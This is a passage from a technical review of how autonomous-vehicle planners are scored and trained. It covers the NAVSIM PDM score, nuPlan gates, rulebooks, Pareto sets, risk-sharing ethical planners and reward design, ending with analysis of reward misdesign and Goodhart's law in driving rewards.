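nuPlan has a different safeguard, aimed at cars that do not move. Its full score is zero if the vehicle makes less than 20 per cent of the progress that the human driver made in the recording. The simulations last 15 seconds, so a short stop may still pass, but a car that never sets off usually fails. Under the PDM formula in NAVSIM, a parked car still scores 0.583 unless the safe maximum is very short. The nuPlan gate has its own drawback, because it can give zero to a car that waited sensibly where the human driver squeezed through.

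*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) extends the PDM score for the second version of NAVSIM. It adds gates for driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights, replaces the comfort term with two new ones, and adds a term for keeping to the lane. The three new terms each have a weight of 2. If the candidates above pass all the new terms, stopping and pushing through tie again at a higher score of 0.688, so the additions don't help the planner choose between them.

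The extended score also excludes a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the recording. This avoids penalising a planner for briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. This exemption works only in testing, because a vehicle on the road has no recording of what a human would do next.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a measure that a planner passes in a given scenario only if every core sub-score is above 0.5, with no averaging. Keeping speed would pass, stopping would fail on progress, and pushing through would fail on TTC. This describes the candidates better than two identical totals do, but a planner with only the two failing options would still need another way to choose between them.

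### PDM-Closed and its successors

PDM-Closed, the planner the score is named after, chooses among its 15 proposals with a formula of this kind. Dauner and colleagues tested how much each part contributes by removing one at a time. In simulations with reactive traffic, the full planner scored 92. It scored 89 without the proposals to either side of the centreline, 88 without the choice of target speeds, and 86 without forecasts of other road users. The Intelligent Driver Model, used on its own with one target speed, scored 77.

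A hybrid planner built on PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. It added a neural network that corrected the plan only beyond the first 2 seconds. Because nuPlan's controller does not use that part of the plan, the network improved the predicted trajectory without changing how the car drove.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested PDM-Closed and other planners in rarer situations, such as overtaking a parked car or meeting people who step into the road. PDM-Closed still scored highest, but its overall score was only 42 per cent. It got past the parked car in just one of ten overtaking scenarios, the one without oncoming traffic. Its proposals stay within 1 metre of the centreline, so in most of these scenarios probably none of them would have cleared the car, and changing the weights could not have helped.

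PDM-Closed did worse than the plain Intelligent Driver Model in scenes with jaywalkers. The researchers say it evaluates speed choices over only 2 seconds, although Dauner and colleagues say its proposals are 4 seconds long. In one scene, PDM-Closed avoided a collision by swerving round the pedestrians at high speed, which is possible when the score counts a near miss as a success.

Many of the neural-network planners published in 2026 still choose by a PDM-style score. In *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one network generates 64 candidates from camera images, and another predicts each candidate's sub-scores. The planner combines these with the official formula and picks the candidate with the highest score. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified PDM score to train a network that ranks candidates. Its planner takes 18 milliseconds per decision, compared with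 101 for the planner it learned from.

In 2024 the best planners in *NAVSIM*'s main comparison scored 84 out of 100. Ang and colleagues report 94.5, and *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.8. The human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8. These figures are not comparable with PDM-Closed's score of 92 in nuPlan, where the planner knew the exact position of every road user and could replan as it drove. Ang and colleagues' planner scored only 48.3 on a harder set of scenes, which were scored with the extended formula.

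Similar totals can also conceal different driving. The table compares human drivers with the 2026 planner FlowR2A, using percentages averaged over all scenes.

| | No at-fault collision | TTC | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| FlowR2A | 98.8 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |

FlowR2A collides more often but makes more progress. The gates stop progress from making up for a collision within a scene, but averaging over many scenes allows it. One collision in 100 scenes lowers the average score by slightly under 1 point, and raising progress by 2.3 percentage points in all the scenes offsets this loss. Training a planner to raise the average can therefore favour more progress even if it causes a few collisions.

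The human drivers' perfect marks also call for some caution, because *NAVSIM* excludes scenes in which the human trajectory scores below 0.8, mostly to remove faulty labels. A trajectory that fails the TTC term can score at most 0.583, so the filter removes all human TTC failures, whether they came from bad labels or bad driving. Human drivers lose 5.2 points, almost all for covering less ground than was possible by PDM-Closed's estimate.

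### Breaking a minor rule to protect a person

Developers can put the aims in order instead of assigning weights. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with priorities between them.

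Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, A violates some higher-ranking rule less. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves down the list only to break ties.

In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can avoid hitting an obstacle only by crossing a double line. Suppose the obstacle is a person 15 metres ahead, the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and the opposite lane is empty. Even if the car immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the person at about 4 metres per second, but if it swerves across the line, it misses them.

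| Rule, most important first | Brake in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Energy transferred to people | Above zero | Zero |
| Crossing a double line | Zero | Above zero |

Crossing the line does better on the top rule, so the planner never applies the rule about road markings. If the car could stop in time, the two options would tie on the top rule, and the road-marking rule would then keep the car in its lane.

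A score built from gates can fail to separate a harmful action from a harmless one. *LLM-Assist* (2024) lists the conditions for a zero in nuPlan, including hitting a pedestrian and driving more than 6 metres into oncoming traffic. A car swerving at 15 metres per second covers 6 metres in 0.4 seconds, so swerving and hitting the pedestrian would probably both score zero, although only the collision hurts somebody.

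Rulebooks also do not forbid any action outright. When every outcome is bad, the planner can still pick the least bad one, which it cannot do with a limit such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety alone. When the car cut in 3 metres ahead, hard braking would remove nearly half of the impact energy, so a planner using a rule that measures energy would choose to brake hard.

Censi and colleagues therefore pay close attention to how a rule measures violations. If a speed-limit rule returns 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has broken the limit cannot reduce its violation score by slowing down again. They suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess speed.

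A strict ranking lets a tiny difference on a high rule outweigh any difference on a lower one. Suppose the top rule measures collision probability, and two routes have probabilities of 1.0 and 1.1 in a million. The planner takes the slightly safer route even if it is an hour longer, and it ranks parking above both. A rule can avoid this problem by returning zero once an action is safe enough. For example, Censi and colleagues' rule for passing a stationary vehicle measures only how far the distance falls short of a set minimum. Somebody has to choose that minimum, as with the parameters of a safety limit.

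### Actions that no other action beats

A planner can also put off choosing weights by first finding the Pareto set, which contains the actions that no other action dominates. One action dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one.

In the three-candidate example, keeping speed dominates stopping because it makes more progress and the two tie on TTC and comfort. It does not dominate pushing through the gap, which makes slightly more progress. The Pareto set therefore contains keeping speed and pushing through, which is the risky action. Stopping, the cautious action, is excluded even though it had the same PDM score as pushing through.

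Pushing through may still be a bad choice, but someone who cared enough about progress could prefer it to keeping speed. Nobody who values these three aims could prefer stopping. The planner can drop dominated actions before anyone has agreed on weights, because they never score best in a weighted sum with positive weights. It then needs another rule to choose among the rest.

The set also becomes less useful as the number of aims grows. If 64 candidates had independent scores on a continuous scale, about 5 would be undominated with two aims, 12 with three and 33 with five. Pass-or-fail terms produce many ties, which would change these numbers, but an action that is best on even one aim is still hard to eliminate.

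Ang and colleagues use the Pareto set in training rather than for the final choice. Their generator learns to reproduce both the candidates with the highest predicted PDM scores and the undominated candidates, which keep different trade-offs between safety, progress and comfort available. On the road, the planner uses the PDM formula to select one candidate.

### Who sets the weights and rankings

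The methods differ most when no action is both safe and comfortable. The table compares them on two choices. In the first, the car can stop gently or push through the gap. In the second, it can only brake hard (TTC 1, progress 0.3, comfort 0) or push through.

| Method | Stop gently or push through | Brake hard or push through |
|---|---|---|
| PDM score | Tie | Push through |
| TTC as a gate | Stop gently | Brake hard |
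| Ranking: TTC, progress, comfort | Stop gently | Brake hard |
| Ranking: comfort, TTC, progress | Stop gently | Push through |
| Pareto set | Keeps both | Keeps both |

In the second choice, the PDM weights have the same effect as ranking comfort above TTC, which few people would defend. This fault is hard to spot in the formula because comfort has the smallest weight.

*NAVSIM* calls its weights of 5 for time to collision (TTC), 5 for progress and 2 for comfort reasonable and robust, because the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their places when all the terms had equal weight. That test ranked planners over thousands of scenes, but the weights can still change which action scores higher in a single scene. For example, a brisk manoeuvre might make full progress but fail the comfort term, while a gentle one passes it but makes half the progress. If both pass the TTC term, the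 brisk manoeuvre scores higher with the original weights (0.833 to 0.792), and the gentle one scores higher with equal weights (0.833 to 0.667).

The competition also does not show how much the comfort weight matters. Every planner in *NAVSIM*'s main comparison scored at least 99.8 per cent on comfort, so the comfort term added nearly the same amount to each total. Comfort can still decide an individual choice, because it is worth as much as 40 per cent of the achievable progress.

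Rankings can be just as sensitive. Censi and colleagues tested two versions of a rulebook on a car passing a stationary vehicle. When keeping a minimum clearance ranked above staying in lane, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. When they swapped the two rules, it stayed in its lane and passed closer than the minimum. In another test, they added two equally ranked rules together, using a constant as a weight, and changing the constant changed the car's path during a lane change near a junction. A ranking therefore still needs weights if some of its rules share a rank.

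In a more serious case, the car could not avoid a crash. The planner was made to detect two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

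An engineer could make that change by splitting one rule into two. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. Manufacturers could decide the rest, and could learn from local drivers details such as how much clearance is usual. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, including rules such as not scaring farm animals.

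The weights in the PDM score have a much less formal history. They come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which used them to rank entries, and NAVSIM adopted them. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) still evaluates its planner with the same formula. Other groups train networks to predict the score, so the weights now influence which actions planners learn to choose.

Researchers have mainly checked these scores against other scores. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through nuPlan and found a correlation of 0.89 between a reduced version of their extended score and nuPlan's closed-loop score. A close match is unsurprising because both scores include terms for collisions, TTC, progress and comfort. The result supports replacing the full simulation with their test, which takes less computation, but it does not show that the scores give delay, hard braking and short TTCs the right relative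 weights. To check the weights, researchers would need to compare the scores with injuries and delays on real roads.

A regulator could more easily rank the rules than assign a weight to each. People without technical training can debate whether protecting a person should rank above obeying a lane marking, but few could say whether comfort should have a weight of 2 or 3. The regulator would still have to define how to measure violations of each rule and when a rule counts as satisfied.

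## Whose risk counts when an action moves danger from one person to another?

A regulator can rank protecting people above every other rule without deciding which people to protect first. A car that moves away from one road user often moves towards another, so the planner has to weigh the danger to each.

Time-based metrics such as time-to-collision (TTC) can't be used to weigh one person's risk against another's. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 30 metres from a stationary truck, a waiting cyclist or an empty parked car, the TTC is 3 seconds in each case. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) criticises TTC and similar metrics because they don't account for how vulnerable a road user is.

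### Probability times harm

A planner can make the comparison by calculating a risk for each person:

Risk = probability of a collision × harm to that person if it happens

The harm differs between the people in a collision, mainly because of speed, mass and protection. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate it from delta-v, the change in speed on impact:

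Delta-v of A = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here v_A and v_B are the two speeds and α is the angle between the directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they meet, and the masses determine each one's share of that speed. The table shows the result when they meet at 10 metres per second.

| Collision | Delta-v of the car | Delta-v of the other |
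|---|---|---|
| 1,500 kg car and 13,500 kg truck | 9 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1,500 kg car and 100 kg cyclist with bicycle | 0.6 m/s | 9.4 m/s |
| 1,500 kg car and empty parked car of equal mass | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |

A second formula converts delta-v into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

Harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × delta-v − c_area))

The result is the estimated probability of an injury graded 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The constants come from American crash data, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The model uses one set of constants for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, so the same delta-v gives a higher harm for a cyclist than for a driver. The model does not count property damage, so the parked car has no harm of its own. It also does not account for age or gender.

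Tejada and Legius, in *Towards a Quantitative “Safety” Metric for Autonomous Vehicles*, add the chance that the vehicle can still avoid the collision:

Risk = probability of the hazard × (1 − probability of avoiding it) × probability of severe injury or death if it occurs

Tejada and Legius calculate risk by multiplying the chance of a hazard, the chance of failing to avoid it and the chance of severe injury. If these are 10, 10 and 20 per cent, the risk is 0.2 per cent. They count only injuries to the autonomous vehicle's own passengers, so running into a cyclist carries almost no risk by this measure.

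### Between a truck and a cyclist

Geisslinger illustrates the problem with a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. The numbers below are invented and are given per million such encounters. They are based on a harm of 0.2 to the passengers if the car hits the truck and 0.6 to the cyclist if it hits the bicycle. They exclude the much smaller harms to the truck driver and to the passengers in a crash with the cyclist.

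| Position of the car | Collisions with truck | Collisions with cyclist | Passengers' risk | Cyclist's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | 30 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| In the middle | 20 | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Near the cyclist | 10 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Moving from the truck's side to the cyclist's side cuts the passengers' risk by two thirds and multiplies the cyclist's by ten. A planner that protects only its passengers drives near the cyclist. One that minimises total risk stays near the truck, and one that tries to equalise the two risks drives in the middle.

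Carmakers have a commercial reason to prefer the first of these planners. According to research that Geisslinger cites, people agree that autonomous vehicles should minimise overall risk, but they prefer a vehicle that puts their own safety first.

### A planner that shares risk

Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, to prevent that kind of selfishness. It generates candidate trajectories by varying the car's sideways position and target speed over the next 2 seconds. A neural network predicts each road user's position as a probability distribution around a most likely path, from which the planner calculates the collision probability at every step. Each road user's risk for a trajectory is the highest value of probability times harm at any step, because adding up the steps would count the same possible collision several times.

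The planner then sorts the candidate trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, heading for a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It considers only the best level that contains any candidates. Among valid trajectories, it chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. If none is valid, it minimises the risk cost alone.

The risk cost combines four terms:

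Risk cost = w_B × Bayes + w_E × equality + w_M × maximin − w_B × responsibility

| Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|
| Bayes | Average risk of all road users |
| Equality | Average difference in risk between every pair of road users |
| Maximin | Greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| Responsibility | Sum of each road user's risk × their share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1 |

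The Bayes term alone would allow a very high risk for one person if that lowered the average risk, and the equality term is meant to prevent this. In the truck example, though, the equality term favours the middle position, which puts more risk on the cyclist than driving near the truck does. The maximin term, which Geisslinger and colleagues base on John Rawls's theory of justice, is the same in all three positions, because moving sideways changes the chance of hitting the cyclist but not the harm a collision would cause. Slowing down would reduce that harm and therefore the maximin term.

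The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who create the danger. The planner calculates the area each road user can reach without breaking traffic rules. If a predicted collision lies outside a pedestrian's area, for instance because the pedestrian would have to run into the road illegally, the pedestrian bears some responsibility. A driver who would run into a vehicle ahead also bears some responsibility, and every motor vehicle bears a little because its mass makes it dangerous.

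Geisslinger and colleagues intend the responsibility term never to make the planner seek a higher risk for the responsible person. As printed, the formula does not guarantee this, because it divides the Bayes term by the number of road users but not the responsibility term. With five road users and a pedestrian whose responsibility is 0.5, the Bayes term adds one fifth of the pedestrian's risk to the cost, and the responsibility term subtracts half of it. On these two terms alone, endangering the pedestrian would lower the cost. Dividing both terms by the number of road users corrects this.

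### What 2,000 simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not consider risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenes. The scenarios covered towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were written to be dangerous. The researchers gave the principles equal weight but left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

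Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison concentrated on the 100 highest values for each group.

- **The car's own occupants:** their risk was similar with the sharing planner and the selfish one.
- **Everyone outside the car:** their risk was clearly lower with the sharing planner.
- **Pedestrians and cyclists:** their risk fell the most, by more than the occupants' rose, but was still higher than that of the other groups.

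The simulated accidents support this less clearly. The sharing and selfish planners caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which the researchers attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The clearest benefit is therefore a reduction in a quantity that the planner calculates and minimises. The planner had been validated only in simulation, so the Munich university where the researchers developed it announced tests on a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

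Geisslinger later tested the maximum acceptable risk separately. The simulated car overtook a slower scooter when there was no limit, but stayed behind it when the limit was one in 10 million, although nobody had programmed a minimum passing distance. This required a 2-second forecast, because with a 1-second forecast the car could already be in danger before the planner detected it.

A stricter limit did not always reduce harm. Over the 2,000 scenarios, total harm in accidents fell from 15.2 with no limit to 12.0 with a limit of one in 100,000, then rose to 12.7 with a limit of one in a million. Geisslinger suggests that slowing or stopping sometimes caused accidents because the simulated traffic did not react. Real drivers usually would react, so we cannot tell from the simulations which limit is best on a real road.

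### Uncertain harm and disputed weights

The planner chooses actions using harm estimates based on little information. It has no data on how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what safety equipment they have. In the truck example, lowering the estimated harm to the cyclist from 0.6 to 0.3 changes the total risk to 6.6 near the truck and 6.4 in the middle, so a planner that minimises total risk moves towards the cyclist.

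The collision probabilities are also incomplete, because they account for uncertainty about where other road users will go but not for errors in detecting them or locating the car. The planner would not have calculated a risk for the woman under the Cruise robotaxi, because the software had lost track of her. Geisslinger acknowledges these gaps and presents the planner as a first proposal that improves on metrics with no measure of vulnerability. That is a reasonable argument for using harm estimates, but not for relying on small differences between them.

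Better data is less help in justifying the weights. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) cites a published critique that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. In the truck example, the equality and Bayes terms conflict. With equal weights, the equality term outweighs the Bayes term and the car drives in the middle. It drives near the truck only if the Bayes weight is more than five times the equality weight.

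That threshold also depends on whom the planner counts. Including the truck driver, whose risk is practically zero, changes the average differences and lowers the threshold from 5 to 1.5. A weight of 2 would therefore put the car in the middle or near the truck, depending on whether the planner counted the truck driver.

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough and that society should agree on how to weight them. Geisslinger then surveyed 247 people, who judged situations without knowing which road user they would be. They prioritised the Bayes principle and gave little importance to equality. But in the simulations, the equality principle seemed to do the most to move risk away from pedestrians and cyclists, presumably because they usually started with the highest risk. A planner that followed the survey more closely might therefore protect pedestrians and cyclists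 less. The respondents were also not representative of the public.

A vote might therefore settle the weights without making them fair to the people most at risk. Paulo and Kirchmair still argue that the public has to decide whom to save, according to *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of their book on regulating self-driving cars.

### How predictable the car looks to others

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. Suppose an autonomous car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has the car's exact path, but the other driver has had no chance to anticipate it.

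The planner's critics also say that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That claim is too strong, because the planner's harm model gives each road user a separate value based on mass and protection. The critics are right about predictability, since the planner does not estimate how uncertain other people are about the car's next move.

Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner calculates two risks between the car and each other road user. The first uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second uses that road user's estimated uncertainty about the car. The planner can minimise only the car's risk (egoistic), only the others' risk (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). They ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on an American highway, with the others' uncertainty set to low, moderate or high.

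The collective version increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the egoistic version, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

The collective version reduced the car's progress only slightly, if at all. At the T-junctions, the car covered about 1 per cent less distance than with the egoistic version. At the merging points, it covered nearly 2 per cent more when other drivers could predict it well, and about 1 per cent less when they could not. In one merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, but slowed and took a larger gap behind them when it was moderate or high.

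The researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand because methods for estimating how other road users predict a car's movements are still at an early stage. A real car would have to infer whether a driver had noticed it, and if it guessed wrong, it could cut in on a driver who hadn't seen it. The simulated road users did not react here either, and the planner did not account for crashes between two other vehicles.

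### Choosing between two collisions on a motorway

Sometimes every available action ends in a crash. *Multi-attribute decision making on mitigating a collision of an autonomous vehicle*, by Gilbert, Petrovic and colleagues, studies a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway when the vehicle ahead suddenly stops. The car can stay in its lane or change to either side, but in every lane it hits the vehicle ahead and is hit by the one behind. Gilbert's doctoral thesis, *Decision making on mitigating a possible collision of an autonomous vehicle*, explains that the assessment covers all the vehicles in the impact so that the car does not make a selfish choice.

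In the basic scenario, all the vehicles start at 70 miles per hour, with those ahead 12 metres away and those behind 20 metres away. The simulator calculates four values for each lane. The researchers set the weights using their own judgement of which value in each pair matters more.

| Measure | Weight | Stay in lane | Change to either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact speed with vehicle ahead | 0.392 | 11.5 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
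| Impact speed with vehicle behind | 0.392 | 11.1 m/s | 9.0 m/s |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre | 0.171 | 8.3 m/s² | 8.8 m/s² |
| TTC | 0.045 | 2.4 s | 3.1 s |

One of the three ranking methods, TOPSIS, scales and weights these values, then builds an imaginary lane from the best value of each measure and another from the worst. A lane scores highly if it is close to the best imaginary lane and far from the worst. Changing lane scores 0.96 and staying scores 0.04. The other two methods also favour changing lane, and the car chooses the slow lane to break the tie. TTC has little influence because it does not directly indicate a risk of injury.

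Impact speed is a better measure of severity than TTC, but it does not measure who gets hurt. When Gilbert and colleagues varied the mass of the vehicle ahead in one lane, the methods favoured hitting a heavier one. In the simulation, a heavier vehicle slows less sharply, which gives the car more room to brake. The impact speed was 3.8 metres per second with a 4,000-kilogram vehicle and 4.5 with a 900-kilogram one.

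If the autonomous car weighs 2,000 kilograms, its delta-v is 2.5 metres per second when it hits the heavy vehicle and 1.4 when it hits the light one. The other vehicle's delta-v is 1.3 if it is heavy and 3.1 if it is light. Choosing to hit the heavy vehicle therefore moves some of the harm onto the car's own passengers, but the ranking cannot account for this because it uses mass only to calculate how the vehicles brake.

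The two collisions can also affect each other. In one run the car stopped 0.23 metres short of the vehicle ahead, and the simulator recorded that collision as avoided, but the vehicle behind hit the car and could have pushed it across the gap. Computing time is another obstacle, because simulating the other vehicles took 4.8 seconds, twice the time available before the crash in the middle lane. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that each vehicle could calculate its own motion and transmit it, but every nearby vehicle would need the equipment.

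### Moving danger onto people who are not involved

Official ethics guidance treats these choices mainly as risk management. Geisslinger and colleagues report that Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving supports balancing risks. In its 2020 recommendations, the European Commission's expert group regards unavoidable dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. It also wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected to a similar level as other road users. A planner that lowers its passengers' risk by driving closer to a cyclist works against that aim.

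The German code also forbids those who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. This rule is stricter than minimising total harm. In Gilbert and colleagues' motorway scenario, changing lane reduces both impact speeds, but the car then hits two vehicles it would have missed by staying in its lane. Their ranking counts the occupants of those vehicles in the same way as the people already in danger.

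The Munich planner does not make this distinction either. Its responsibility term reduces the weight given to people who caused the danger, but a bystander on the pavement and a blameless cyclist directly ahead both have a responsibility of zero. Developers could add a constraint that rejects any action raising an uninvolved person's risk above a set level. That level would have to allow the small risks that road users impose on one another all the time, because at zero the car could not move even slightly towards a cyclist to give a truck more room.

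## What happens when a combined score is itself optimised?

The weights in a score have more influence when developers use the score to train the planner as well as to choose among its candidates. If the score overrates one of a fixed set of candidates, the planner may choose badly in that scene. But a planner trained on the same score learns to generate such candidates wherever they score highly.

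### Training a planner on a score

Developers usually train a network to imitate human drivers first, then apply reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of this later stage, most of the reinforcement-learning methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a technique borrowed from language-model training.

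For each scene, GRPO samples a group of trajectories from the network, scores them, and compares each score with the average:

Advantage = (trajectory's score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Limits on each update keep the changes gradual.

Suppose the group contains the three candidates from the PDM example and a fourth that hits another car. The scores are 0.958 for keeping speed, 0.583 for stopping, 0.583 for pushing through a tight gap and 0 for the collision. The advantages are then 1.25, 0.15, 0.15 and −1.55, so training encourages the car to push through the gap exactly as much as to stop.

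*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines what a planner learns first when its reward is the PDM score. Progress makes up 5/12 of the weighted sum and was the easiest term to raise, so the planner began by driving forward more aggressively. Collisions and road departures increased, and the total score fell below its starting value before it began to recover with further training.

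They then divided the training into two stages. The first used the PDM score, and the second rewarded plans that avoided collisions, stayed on the road and ended near the human driver's position. With half as many passes through the training data, the planner scored 91.8 out of 100, compared with 90.2 under its original training. The table shows where the gain came from.

| Term | Original training | Two-stage training |
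|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Drivable area | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| TTC | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Progress | 83.7 | 88.9 |

All three safety terms got slightly worse, but progress improved enough to raise the combined score. The same method improved the safety terms for another planner, ReCogDrive, and slightly reduced its progress.

### Searching for the highest predicted score

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and optimise the score while the car is driving. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called TOAD that does this. It starts from the planner's chosen trajectory and samples 64 variations of its accelerations and turning rates. It keeps the 8 that a scoring network rates highest, samples 64 more around those, and repeats. At the end it compares the average of the last 8 with the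 original trajectory and returns whichever has the better predicted score.

Because the scoring network only predicts the score, searching more candidates can turn up larger prediction errors instead of better trajectories. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 64 predictions will be too high by about 0.12 on average, and the highest of 640 by about 0.16.

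Xu and colleagues limit this problem by penalising candidates far from the planner's own choice, where the scoring network is less reliable. They also found that scoring networks trained on a fixed list of trajectories scored those trajectories accurately but made large errors on others. Searching with these networks gave worse results than not searching.

With a more reliable scoring network, TOAD improved every planner tested. On the harder NAVSIM scenes, the extended PDM score rose from 34.7 to 49.8 for the weakest planner and from 54.6 to 56.3 for the strongest. *DriveTTO* (2026) reports that TOAD raised the score of the ZTRS planner from 46.2 to 49.7, although Xu and colleagues measured a smaller gain, from 48.1 to 49.2.

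### Goodhart's law in a car-following reward

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Human drivers who score well for safety and progress usually also steer smoothly and keep to their own side of the road, so the score is a fair guide to those habits even if it does not measure them. But optimisation favours whatever raises the score, so a planner can lose those habits and still score well.

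A simple reward for following another car shows how this happens. The formula and weights here are invented:

Reward per second = headway term − 2 × TTC shortfall − 0.1 × jerk²

The headway term is 1 at a time headway of 1.5 seconds and falls steadily to 0 at 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. It is also 0 when there is no vehicle ahead. The TTC shortfall is how many seconds TTC is below 3. Jerk is in metres per second cubed.

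This reward corrects TTC's failure to penalise tailgating. A car travelling at 20 metres per second gets no points for following 5 metres behind another car at the same speed, but gets 1 point per second for following 30 metres behind.

But it also creates a reason not to overtake. Over 10 kilometres behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second, the car can score 500 points. If it passes the lorry and drives on an empty road at 25 metres per second, it arrives 100 seconds earlier but scores almost nothing. A planner that maximises the total stays behind the lorry, because the car gets points for each second of good following rather than for completing the journey.

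The jerk term can also discourage emergency braking. Braking that builds up to 6 metres per second squared in half a second has a jerk of 12 metres per second cubed, which loses 7.2 points. Spending one second at a TTC of 1 second loses only 4. Unless a crash carries a large separate penalty, the planner may score higher by staying in danger than by braking hard.

Rewards used in practice combine more terms. Reddy and colleagues train their ranking network with a reward that includes TTC, comfort, progress, speed-limit compliance and closeness to the vehicle ahead. More terms cover more kinds of behaviour, but each one adds a weight that developers can get wrong.

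### Rewards that preferred a crash to a parked car

Researchers had found serious faults in driving rewards before planners began to train on the PDM score. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail and could calculate the rewards for whole trips in nine of those.

Their first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everybody would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total. This can happen when the points for distance outweigh the collision penalty. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision, a car that crashes after 500 metres ends with 400 points, while a parked car has none.

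The second test measures how much risk a reward accepts. It adds a trip that reaches the destination and finds the chance of success, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

p × reward for arriving + (1 − p) × reward for crashing halfway = reward for staying parked

Suppose arriving after 10 kilometres earns 100 points, crashing halfway earns −900 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when 90% of trips succeed, which means nine successful trips for each crash, or one crash every 95 kilometres. A planner that crashed slightly less often would score higher on average by driving than by staying parked.

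Knox and colleagues compared these distances with human crash rates. All nine rewards allowed more crashes per kilometre than their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many. The estimate is rough, because it multiplies the crash rate for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol, but it would have to be about 2,000 times too low to match even the strictest reward. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

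The tests show what driving the rewards permit, but they don't measure how often the trained cars crashed. A planner may still drive safely if it loses few points by doing so. A practical argument for small collision penalties is that a large one, early in training, can teach a planner never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can instead start from a planner that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually during training.

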